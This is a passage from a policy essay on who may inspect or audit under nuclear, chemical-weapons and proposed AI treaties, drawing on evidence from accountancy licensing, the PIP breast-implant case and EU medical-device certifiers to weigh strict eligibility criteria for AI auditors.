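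Iran has since restricted inspections much further. By late 2026, about 18 months after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the agency's inspectors could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. Iran wanted a broader political agreement before letting them return to other sites. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reports that it also declined talks on resuming inspections, citing the security situation. A treaty that gave states no veto over individual inspectors would not have prevented this, because Iran refused access to all inspectors.

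A state's veto over inspectors is still dangerous because the state can use it while formally complying with the treaty. Refusing to admit any inspectors would be a violation every other party could see, but if a state vetoes the best third of them, inspections continue and the other parties have to argue about the quality of the inspections.

Governments can also have sincere suspicions. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, claimed that the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he believed it, any government whose facilities an adversary has just bombed would ask who will read the inspectors' reports. An AI developer's government would ask a similar question about an auditor's notes on data centre security.

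### Listing and objecting under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also gives states a veto, but with a different default and a delay. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the convention's agency, proposes inspectors to all member states at once:

1. The Secretariat sends each state the names, nationalities and ranks of the proposed inspectors, with their qualifications and professional experience.
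2. The state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone in writing. It may give a reason but doesn't have to. If it doesn't reply, it has accepted everyone.
3. A rejected inspector cannot work on that state's territory but can still work elsewhere. The Secretariat proposes further names if it needs them.
4. The state can object later to someone it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it.
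5. Once the agency has notified the state of an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone on the list for that team.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can delay an inspector's appointment by not replying, because silence does not count as acceptance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to object in writing if it wants to reject an inspector, and the other parties can later cite that objection against it.

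If these rules had applied to Iran in 2023, its withdrawals would have taken effect on 16 October at the earliest. Until then, the agency could have announced more inspections with the same experts on the teams, and Iran could not have removed them. The agency would still have lost a third of its most experienced people after that, but a month's delay could matter a great deal if inspectors suspected a violation and wanted to look quickly.

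The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a broader test for challenging refusals. States must accept enough inspectors for the agency to rotate them. The Director-General must refer the matter to the Executive Council, another body of governments, if refusals leave too few inspectors or "otherwise" hamper the agency's work. A single mass withdrawal of enrichment experts would easily fit that wording, whereas under INFCIRC/153 Iran could have argued that it hadn't refused anyone repeatedly.

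The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates inspectors from national observers. An inspector works for the agency, while an observer is defined as a representative of a state, such as the one that requested the inspection. That state can therefore send someone to watch, but the agency's inspectors draw the conclusions. Members of an inspection team also may not do any professional or commercial work for personal profit on the inspected state's territory. This independence criterion is precise but narrow, since it would not stop an inspector from owning shares in a company there.

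### Treaty text, annex or agency decision

Negotiators can spread their criteria across several places, as they did in the chemical convention. Article VIII of the main text requires staff of the highest competence and integrity and allows only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors. According to the contents list from the OPCW, the convention's agency, the procedure for objections is in an annex. The Secretariat decides which specialists to recruit and writes a manual of detailed inspection procedures, following guidelines that the member states approve.

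All three annexes to the chemical convention are as binding as the convention itself, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, but most of their administrative or technical provisions are easier to change. Under Article XV, an amendment to the main text needs the support of a majority of all member states, with no votes against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Most administrative or technical changes to the annexes need only a recommendation from the Executive Council and no objection from any state within 90 days. They normally take effect 180 days after approval, which is at least nine months after the recommendation. If any state objects, the question goes to the conference of member states.

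INFCIRC/153 has a similar division on a smaller scale. Part I contains the state's right to refuse inspectors, and Part II contains the 30-day procedure. The IAEA and the state must both agree to any amendment, but they can use a simplified procedure to amend Part II. Each agreement is bilateral, so changing the template would not automatically change agreements already signed.

| Place | Who must agree to a change | What suits it | Main risk |
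|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Most or all parties, often with ratification | The state's right to object and the limits on it | Nobody can remove outdated wording |
| Annex | The parties, through a simpler procedure | Independence rules, such as waiting periods and bans on shareholdings | States dispute whether a change is merely technical |
| Agency decision | The agency's staff or governing council | The skills required for each kind of inspection | States suspect the agency of favouring a rival |

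A list of AI inspectors' skills negotiated in 2023 would probably have included testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge. It might well have omitted keeping a hacking agent inside its test environment, which turned out to be essential in 2026. An agency could add that skill in weeks. Independence rules need changing less often, so an annex is a reasonable place for them. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends a similar division for certification schemes, with an emphasis on governance criteria of lasting value and technical criteria that are adjusted as the technology changes.

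The treaty's main text should include the right to object to inspectors, because few governments would ratify without knowing whether they could refuse a foreign inspector. It should also state the limits of that right. Otherwise, an agency could decide by itself that a state had used up its objections, and the state would have given up a veto without realising it.

### What AI proposals provide

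The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for stopping the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold, and monitor those above 10²². The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join. The council would appoint the head of a technical agency, and each council member could veto the agency's decisions.

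The draft has at least four groups of people doing the checking:

- **Inspectors at training sites** would represent the United States and China. A monitored run could not start until both countries' inspectors, physically present at the site, had approved it in writing.
- **Embedded auditors**, also from the two countries, would work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.
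- **Challenge inspectors** would visit sites suspected of violations. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team, and the agency would help to maintain lists of approved people.
- **Agency officials** would evaluate models trained within the limits.

Scher and colleagues specify who supplies or approves most inspectors, but Articles II to XIV set no qualifications for them, including on technical expertise, shareholdings or past employment. A physicist who had never trained a model could therefore approve a training run, as could someone who had left a competitor of the company a week earlier.

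In a treaty between two rivals, such as the United States and China, an inspector doesn't need to be impartial if an inspector from the other side works alongside her and can refuse to sign the report. Each government trusts its own inspector and can choose her by whatever criteria it likes. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side took part in checking the other.

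Pairing American and Chinese inspectors works less well for other countries. A French company that wants to start a monitored run needs approval from inspectors from both countries, which have competing AI industries. France has no inspector of its own in that decision, and the draft gives it no express right to object to a particular inspector. A rule against inspectors with recent ties to the company's competitors would therefore matter more to France than to the United States or China.

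Inspectors need technical expertise even when they work in pairs. They would have to confirm that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, and someone trying to cheat would disguise a new method as an old one. Two loyal but inexperienced inspectors could both miss it. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. The people best able to recognise a forbidden method are therefore mostly those whose research the treaty would restrict. Barring former employees of AI companies from inspection work would exclude most of them.

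The treaty would also put many of those researchers out of work, which could make them easier to recruit. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent for incentives, a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful activities. Inspection could provide similar work for AI researchers. Each researcher could wait a fixed period before inspecting her former employer but inspect other companies immediately.

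Challenge inspections would need a pool of inspectors whom both sides accept. In a hypothetical example, the agency has 60 qualified candidates: 25 Americans, 20 Chinese and 15 from other countries. China requests an inspection of an American data centre. The United States rejects all the Chinese candidates, and China rejects all the Americans. Each then rejects a different five of the remaining 15. That leaves five inspectors, and perhaps none of them understands the data centre's chips.

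The inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, so the parties would need to agree on names well beforehand. Unlike the chemical convention, though, the draft does not ban removing inspectors once an inspection has been announced, so a government could then try to withdraw its approval of the best expert. Adding the ban would take one sentence, but it would not solve the larger problem that challenge inspections need consensus in the Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory before anyone discussed the team.

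The draft makes it fairly easy to add eligibility criteria later. The agency could propose them as part of its protocols, subject to a veto by the United States or China. In an emergency, the agency's head could immediately change computing thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days, but not eligibility criteria. The Executive Council could also amend the treaty by consensus. Other parties could only recommend amendments, so the two countries could later remove a provision for neutral inspectors without the agreement of a smaller country that had joined because of it.

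Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies by checking whether each country's regulation of AI met international standards. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. Each government would remain responsible for supervising its own developers.

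Under this arrangement, the national regulator would decide who may audit a developer, and the international organisation would need assessors who can judge the regulator. Those assessors could mostly read laws and enforcement records, so a government would have less reason to fear that they would steal a model. The weak point is that a government could protect its national champion by approving friendly auditors. The organisation could make eligibility rules part of its standards. For example, it could certify only countries where someone other than the developer checks the auditor's independence, a requirement the Illinois law would not meet.

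Government institutes could also serve as auditors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance. The institutes already have some of the necessary staff, but a foreign institute is part of a foreign government, so the treaty would probably need rules for objecting to whole institutes as well as to individuals.

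Governments have already agreed on one relevant treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 26, each party must have at least one mechanism for overseeing compliance with the convention. It must ensure that the mechanism is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. These criteria apply to national bodies that oversee compliance with the convention's obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not to the auditors that developers hire.

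The wording is very open, but this causes less trouble than it would in an arms control treaty, because each government interprets "expertise" for its own bodies and no foreign inspectors visit companies. A government could assign the task to an existing regulator with a few AI specialists and claim to comply. The other parties could question this, but they couldn't send their own experts instead.

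### Fixed criteria or agency discretion

Governments that distrust each other have good reason to want eligibility criteria in the treaty itself, where legislators can read them before ratifying and a later head of the agency cannot quietly relax them. Scher and colleagues defend their numerical limits on training by arguing that numbers avoid disputes over what vaguer language means. By the same reasoning, a ban on inspectors who worked for the inspected company in the past 24 months would cause fewer disputes than a requirement that inspectors be impartial.

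But numerical criteria can only settle disputes about what they measure, and governments mostly worry about an inspector's loyalty. No period since her last job can prove that she won't talk to her country's intelligence service, so governments would keep their veto however detailed the other criteria were. Detailed qualifications could even give them new excuses for delay. If the treaty required "five years' experience in frontier AI", the inspected state could spend weeks disputing whether an inspector's second job counted.

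Fixed criteria are also hard to weaken under political pressure, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage of requiring consensus to amend their treaty. But the same requirement makes the criteria hard to strengthen. If a scandal showed that inspectors should not hold shares in rival developers, a single member of the Executive Council could block the stricter rule.

An agency with discretion over inspectors' qualifications could respond faster, because it would see which inspections had missed something and could hire people with the missing skills before the next one. INFCIRC/153 already obliges the IAEA to take full account of technological developments in its methods. It would be odd to expect this of an agency but prevent it from updating the qualifications of the people who use those methods.

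Iran's case shows the limits of that discretion. The IAEA was free to recruit excellent enrichment experts and did so, but it could not make Iran admit them. An agency may also choose cautiously if it depends on the states it inspects. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would appoint the agency's head and could recall them, so the head might prefer an uncontroversial inspector to a better one. The treaty could forbid a recall over the choice of an inspector, but the two governments could easily give another reason.

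Limiting the veto itself would help more. For instance, the agency could keep a separate list for each specialty, such as chips, training code and information security, and let each state reject up to a fifth of each list without giving a reason. With ten people on every list, at least eight would remain in each specialty. Iran could not have removed a third of the enrichment experts under this rule. To reject anyone beyond that fifth, a state would have to give its reasons in confidence to a small panel, which would decide within two weeks. The inspector would stay off the state's territory until then.

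Some governments would refuse to ratify a treaty with such a limit. A state that believed three of the ten chip experts were spies would not want to tell a panel how it knew. The panel could accept one such claim per state each year without proof, which would allow a few bad-faith objections. The agency would also need 30 specialists to fill three lists of ten, which is a lot to recruit from such a small field.

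## Whether strict criteria make developers more accountable

Governments argue over who may inspect because a different inspector may reach a different conclusion. Supporters of strict criteria for auditors make the same assumption about frontier developers. They want developers to be accountable, meaning that outsiders can find out whether a company kept its obligations and impose consequences if it didn't. Their argument has four premises:

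1. Developers that can choose freely will prefer lenient auditors.
2. Officials can use criteria to identify better auditors in advance.
3. The auditors that the criteria exclude are worse than those they admit.
4. Enough good auditors remain to do the work.

If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, strict criteria will do little good and may do harm. Nobody can yet test the assumptions on compulsory audits of frontier developers, because the first are not due until 2028. The available evidence comes from accountancy, pollution control and medical devices.

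### Do companies prefer lenient auditors?

In the Gujarat experiment, the same auditors reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them, which suggests that many auditors are more lenient with companies that hire them. The evidence from American accountancy is more mixed. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another's work under a scheme run by their professional institute, and each firm could choose its own reviewer. Even so, firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one, according to a 2005 study by Hilary and Lennox cited in *Literature Review of the PCAOB* (Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani, 2017), so at least some companies were willing to pay for an auditor with a good record.

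The difference is probably due to who reads the report. Investors read a company's accounts and may demand a higher return if they don't trust the auditor. A factory's pollution report went to a regulator, and the factory gained nothing from a strict auditor.

Frontier developers are somewhere in between. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR in even though it publishes its criticisms, presumably because approval from a lenient auditor would not have impressed anyone. Business customers may also want rigorous audits. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,800 companies by the accounting firm KPMG, 91 per cent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure the ethical use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But KPMG sells audits, and respondents could praise them without committing to pay for them.

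The premise is more plausible for the compulsory audits in Illinois than for the embedded evaluators of 2026. A developer that has to buy an audit every year may only want to get it over with, while one that volunteers for an audit usually wants to be believed.

### Can criteria pick out better auditors?

The licensing of American accountants provides an unusually good test of a stricter entry requirement. Candidates once had to pass a national exam and complete 120 semester hours of college courses, which usually took four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, adding about a year of study. Other states followed at different times, and by 2016 all 54 licensing jurisdictions had adopted the rule.

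Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used these different dates to compare universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that had not yet done so, from 1984 to 2004. The rule reduced the number of first-time exam takers by about 15 per cent. The number who passed all four sections in one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the rule seems to have deterred strong candidates about as much as weak ones, and the exam would have kept out the weakest anyway.

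Barrios found no sign that the extra year made better accountants of those who stayed. He collected the LinkedIn résumés of 17,592 accountants from 11 states and compared people of the same sex who had started work in the same year. Those subject to the rule did not win promotion sooner, reach partner sooner, or stay longer with an employer or in public accounting. Their job descriptions were slightly shorter than other people's and no more complex.

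Promotion is an indirect measure of how well someone audits, and the data come from résumés that people wrote themselves. The measure can still pick up differences, since accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without. The study found no visible benefit from one addition to the licensing requirements. This doesn't show that licensing itself is useless, because everyone in the sample held a licence.

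That addition was poorly targeted because most states did not require more accounting or business courses, so a candidate could fill the extra hours with a second major in an unrelated subject. A similar rule for AI might require a doctorate in any science, or a year-long certificate that covers nothing about eliciting a model's abilities. Such a rule could well deter the best candidates most, since a talented model evaluator who spends a year on a certificate gives up a year's salary at a developer, while someone without such an offer loses less.

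The extra year of study is also harder for some candidates to afford. In *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, Sutherland (2023) found that the number of new minority candidates fell by 13 per cent more than the number of other new candidates, and linked the gap to family income and financial aid. According to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*, at least half of the states have been creating routes to a licence that count experience in place of some of the study.

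Evidence about a person's actual work looks more useful. In a 2009 study that Lillywhite and colleagues summarise, audit firms with more weaknesses identified in peer review were more likely to face a malpractice claim. An appointing body could similarly have independent specialists review two of an applicant's past audits. The body should choose the audits and the reviewers itself, since critics of the accountants' peer review scheme objected that firms had a say in both.

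This doesn't weaken the case for strict rules on auditors' financial interests. Banning auditors from owning shares in the developers they audit removes a reason to be lenient, so the ban can be justified even if it doesn't predict auditors' skill.

### Are the excluded auditors worse?

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act required every firm that audits American listed companies to register with a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and other active firms every three years. By the end of 2008, 618 small audit firms had left the market, according to figures that Lillywhite and colleagues cite.

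In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox compared the small audit firms that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with those that stayed. The firms that left were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and they got worse reports when they were reviewed or inspected. Their clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a "going concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. DeFond and Lennox concluded that the Act had improved auditing by driving out bad auditors.

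Fargher, Jiang and Yu (2018), in *Further evidence on the effect of regulation*, checked this conclusion with two measures taken from the clients' accounts. One was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and is therefore easy to manipulate. The other was the likelihood that the client would have to correct its accounts later. Fargher and colleagues did not find that the small firms that left were worse on either measure than the small firms that took over their clients.

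Both results may be right, because going-concern opinions reflect an auditor's willingness to give a client bad news, while accruals and corrections reflect whether the accounts were sound. The firms that left may have been more timid without having worse clients. Both measures are also imperfect, since a new auditor might issue more warnings out of nervousness about an unfamiliar client, and companies with lax auditors may make fewer corrections because nobody finds the mistakes. On balance, the evidence suggests that the firms that left were somewhat worse, but not by enough to show up in every measure.

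A bigger difficulty in applying this to AI is that nobody refused these firms registration. The prospect of inspection apparently led them to leave. The registration fee was low, and partners at firms that left told researchers they worried about closer scrutiny and the cost of liability insurance. California's register has no regular inspections, so a lenient AI auditor has much less reason to stay away. If the agency inspected auditors, some of the weaker ones might leave even without a definition of "competence" precise enough to exclude them.

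### Would enough good auditors remain?

Accountancy has enough auditors again, according to MIT Sloan, but training them takes several years, and the shortage after Sarbanes-Oxley remains a warning to other regulators. Larger accountancy firms could absorb the clients of the 618 small firms that left, but a field as small as frontier AI auditing might lose a whole specialty if a few organisations left.

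When some audit firms leave the market, the quality of the remaining firms can also change. Lillywhite and colleagues report a concern that the largest accounting firms gained the power to raise prices. They also report a finding that small firms merged more often after the Act. Clients of the merged firms were less likely to receive going-concern opinions, so the mergers may have undone some of the improvement that DeFond and Lennox found.

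### An illustration with 20 auditors

In a hypothetical country with 20 auditors, 12 are lenient, meaning they would approve a developer whose controls a rigorous auditor would fail. A strict rule admits six of the eight rigorous auditors and only two of the lenient ones. Nothing in the evidence from accountancy suggests that legislators could easily write a rule this good.

The table shows a developer's chance of getting a lenient auditor. In the middle case, three randomly chosen auditors submit bids, and the developer hires the most lenient one.

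| Rule | Auditors admitted | Random assignment | Most lenient of three bidders | Free search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 rigorous, 12 lenient | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Strict rule that tracks quality | 6 rigorous, 2 lenient | 25% | 64% | 100% |
| Strict rule unrelated to quality | Any 8 of the 20 | 60% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Under random assignment, the good rule cuts the chance of getting a lenient auditor from 60 to 25 per cent. A developer that chooses its own auditor and searches hard will still find a lenient one, because it needs only one. The rule helps a little if the developer has time to consider only three bids. A rule as ineffective as the 150-hour requirement seems to have been would change only the number of auditors.

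The strict rule has more effect if auditors are busy. Suppose six developers each need an audit and an auditor can serve only one at a time. The rule would reduce the number of developers that could hire lenient auditors from six to two. But a lenient audit takes less time than a rigorous one, so the two lenient firms could probably serve more clients than the rigorous firms could.

In the example, leniency is a fixed trait, but the Gujarat auditors behaved differently depending on who had hired them. If two of the six rigorous auditors would become lenient to keep a client, half of the admitted auditors would be lenient when developers choose their own auditors. Under random assignment, the figure would stay at 25 per cent. Legislators who could pass only one reform would therefore do better to change who appoints the auditor than to keep tightening the criteria.

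### The breast-implant maker with a certified quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants that contained industrial-grade silicone. EU law required a notified body, an officially designated inspection organisation, to assess the manufacturer's quality system. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection bodies that Koivula and Tlaie propose as a model for AI. TÜV Rheinland certified the system, and thousands of women received the implants.

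TÜV Rheinland was experienced and officially approved, so it would probably have passed any ordinary eligibility test. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported TÜV's defence that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it never had to check the implants themselves.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sought €40,000 in compensation, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the unapproved silicone, according to the London barristers' chambers Brick Court. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, by the law firm Bristows, explains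 that the body otherwise had some discretion over how to do its work, as long as it acted with due diligence.

French courts struggled to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been diligent enough:

- In 2013 a court held it liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros.
- In July 2015 an appeal court cleared it, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages.
- In February 2021 judges in Aix-en-Provence ordered it to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes their finding that it should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made.
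- In May 2021 a Paris appeal court also found it negligent, according to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021).
- In May 2023 France's highest civil court gave four decisions on appeals from judgments of 2021. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes those earlier judgments as very different from one another.
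- In 2024 the same court held that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite decisions from January and June.

The PIP case shows that a well-qualified auditor may never check what matters if its instructions don't require it to. But it is one notorious failure, so it can't show how often notified bodies catch dangerous products. PIP was also committing fraud, which is a different problem from an honest developer having weak controls.

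The same could easily happen in an AI audit. A certifier could confirm that a developer has a procedure for testing every large model without checking whether its list of models is complete. The equivalent of counting PIP's gel would be to compare the computing time the developer bought or used with the training runs it declared. A large unexplained gap might mean the developer had trained a model and kept it off the list. Someone with ordinary accounting skills could do this in a few days, if the law gave her access to the invoices and required her to check them.

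### Access, publication, liability and sanctions

Accountability also depends on access. The PCAOB's inspectors have a legal right to see confidential documents and choose which firms and audits to examine, whereas METR had to agree on its questions with OpenAI.

Published inspection reports give outsiders information they can act on. The PCAOB publishes more than 150 a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). But the board may publish weaknesses in an audit firm's internal controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong incentive to fix them, but clients learn less. Research that Lillywhite and colleagues describe found that clients paid little attention to the board's reports when choosing auditors, even though they had responded to the old peer reviews.

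Naming the person responsible for an audit may also help. A 2013 study in the same review found that when British companies had to disclose the lead partner on each audit, auditors issued more critical opinions, clients manipulated their profits less, and audit fees rose. Illinois already requires the audit report to name the people who worked on it, but much of the benefit would be lost if a developer could redact those names.

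Liability makes a careless audit expensive, but the PIP litigation took more than a decade and one group of women had to return their compensation. A legislature could simplify claims by listing a few checks that every audit must include, because an auditor that skipped one would have trouble arguing that it had been diligent. Unlimited liability would be a mistake in such a small field. Insurance costs helped drive small accounting firms out of the market, and a nonprofit such as METR could not pay damages on the scale that TÜV Rheinland faced.

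Sanctions seem to change the behaviour of auditors who have already qualified. In *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement*, Guo studied audit firms that regulators had punished because their staff cheated in professional exams. Afterwards, the firms were more likely to report that a client's internal controls were inadequate. The clients they criticised later had to correct their accounts, so the auditors were apparently finding real problems rather than just protecting themselves. The firms also charged more for the extra work, and some clients left.

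Studies of PCAOB inspections support the same conclusion. Clients' discretionary accruals fell after the board inspected their auditors, which suggests that the auditors had become stricter about managers' estimates. Because these auditors stayed in the market, the findings are better evidence for inspecting auditors than for excluding them.

Inspection is expensive but could be affordable in a field this small. The PCAOB employed 851 people and spent about $250 million in 2015, including about $153,000 on registration and inspection for each audit it examined that year. At that rate, California could re-examine parts of six frontier audits for about $920,000. The cost would probably be higher, because the agency would need specialists in testing models and could not spread its overheads across an existing inspectorate.

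The inspectors also need protection from political pressure. The September 2026 *CLS Blue Sky Blog* article raises the question of whether the board or the federal agency above it is trying to dilute inspection findings for the largest and most influential firms. In an earlier letter to the board, Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained of frequent deficiencies in the audits of public companies. More than 20 years after Congress created the system, all of those auditors had registered and many had faced repeated inspections, so registration alone had not made their work reliable.

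### The best case for registration and designation

Supporters of AB 1405 could accept almost all of this and still defend the law. Auditors can register without first proving superior quality, so registration depends little on officials' ability to pick the best auditors and excludes few people. Its purpose is to make auditors visible and hold them to some basic rules.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that almost nothing in American law governed AI auditors' standards or ethics. Commenting on the bill's first version, it said that a public list would help people judge whether an auditor was trustworthy, that conflict-of-interest rules should prevent the most egregious manipulation, and that old records could support later reforms. The group called the requirements "very basic"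 and wanted the state to build on them.

The records may be the most valuable part. The accountancy studies were possible because researchers could identify the firms, see who audited whom and compare results over many years. Nobody can do this for AI auditors yet. If California kept good data from 2029, officials could eventually learn whether auditors with a particular credential missed fewer problems, and drop the credential if they didn't.

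Registration may also increase the supply of auditors. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of hiring software offers some support, since the Assembly committee credits it with creating many of today's AI audit firms. The comparison is imperfect because AB 1405 doesn't itself require anyone to buy an audit, and hiring software is easier to check than a frontier model. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a single list would help companies that had never bought an audit to find one, and that helping companies comply was cheaper than punishing them.

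The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed the bill, objected that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. Supporters can fairly answer that these gaps are reasons to pass a law on auditors' conduct. The profession may take a long time to mature if legislators won't regulate it until it has matured and auditors won't invest in training until they have a reliable market.

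The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had already gone further in March 2024 by recommending that the government help create certifications for auditors, according to the Senate committee. It thought the need to protect sensitive information and ensure independence and expertise might justify certification. Where no agreed standards exist, it wanted evaluators to show their work so that others could evaluate them.

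SB 813 has officials judge auditors before designating them. Because designation is voluntary, strict criteria are less dangerous than they would be for a compulsory licence. The main worry is that auditors won't apply. Experience in accountancy is somewhat reassuring, since small firms with no listed clients registered with the PCAOB voluntarily because they thought it would signal quality to other customers.

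That signal was partly misleading, because registering didn't prove that a firm was any good. The title of designated auditor under SB 813 could mean more if officials examine applicants carefully. Developers could still avoid the strictest designated auditors, or hire a firm without the title. But once California had designated a dozen good auditors, a developer that hired an unknown firm could no longer claim that nobody better was available.

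## Whether strict criteria hinder adaptation to new technology

The auditors California designates in 2028 could know everything the job requires that year and be out of date by 2030. Opponents of strict criteria argue that the skills an audit needs change faster than written criteria do, so the criteria would reject people with useful new skills and admit people with obsolete ones. Strict criteria also shrink an already small pool of auditors and are easiest for large, established firms to satisfy. The argument also requires that this harm outweigh any improvement the criteria bring to audits.

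### How fast tests and criteria age

Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in the California Senate in February 2025. Under the final text on GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028, just over 34 months after the bill was introduced, to publish its criteria for designating auditors.

Tests of AI models can become obsolete much faster than that. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models did too well for it to measure further progress. Two such tests could have been launched and saturated, one after the other, between SB 813's introduction and the deadline for its criteria. The agency's share of that time, almost 16 months from the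 governor's signature, is itself longer than Tier 4 lasted.

METR had a similar problem measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the newest models had already reached. If a legislature had required auditors in 2025 to have experience with those tasks, meeting that requirement would now be weak evidence that they could test the latest models.

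Neither example shows that the testers' skills went out of date. The people who built those tests are obvious candidates to build harder ones, and part of their job is noticing when a test has stopped measuring anything. A criterion that names a particular test goes out of date with that test, but an official applying SB 813's "sufficient technical expertise" in 2030 can ask about the methods of 2030. SB 813 also lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The timetable is therefore a good argument against listing techniques in the criteria, but a weak one against having officials vet auditors.

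Some of the necessary skills change, as the need to contain hacking agents showed in 2026. But other security criteria, such as a duty to keep a developer's secrets, hardly change.

Independence criteria, such as a ban on owning a developer's shares, also go out of date slowly. New kinds of dependence do appear. An older list of financial interests might have omitted free model credits, for example, which METR used in its Hugging Face inquiry. Drafters can add credits to the list without rewriting the ban on shares.

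Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditing standards set durable goals and let practices evolve, because traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They also warn that overly flexible standards would let developers shop for a favourable opinion.

Loose criteria don't guarantee that auditors will keep up, either. Better elicitation may show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claimed, so a developer paying for an audit may be content with an auditor who uses old methods. A requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques, like the one in the EU Code, gives auditors a reason to update their methods, and nobody has to redraft it each year.

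### Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers

Strict criteria have shrunk a pool of auditors before. The EU's notified bodies, which include the certifier in the PIP breast-implant case, check medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* recounts how the medical journal *BMJ* and other publications used a fake hip implant to show how a substandard product could pass these checks. Closer scrutiny followed, and the number of notified bodies under the old rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years.

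The Medical Device Regulation, which entered into force in 2017, required certifiers to requalify under much stricter requirements. Authorities approved the first certifier, the British standards organisation BSI, in January 2019. The yearly figures from 2020 to 2023 come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the certifiers' own association.

| Date | Rules | Approved certifiers |
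|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Old directive | 75 |
| January 2019 | New regulation | 1 |
| February 2020 | New regulation | 11 |
| 2020 | New regulation | 18 |
| 2021 | New regulation | 25 |
| 2022 | New regulation | 36 |
| 2023 | New regulation | 42 |
| May 2024 | New regulation | 46 |

The regulation began to apply to manufacturers in May 2021. That year, there were a third as many certifiers as in 2013. Capacity may have fallen by less than that, because the remaining certifiers could hire more staff, but each device also took more work. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* reports that certifiers now had to assess the clinical evaluation report for every device they examined, which required qualified experts. The article also reports that manufacturers' registration costs rose steeply, and predicts that fewer dental products will reach the market as a result.

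*Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* describes how regulators eventually extended the transition period for manufacturers and issued guidance that let older devices onto the market with expired certificates. The stricter test for certifiers had therefore helped to delay the main point of the reform, a stricter test for devices.

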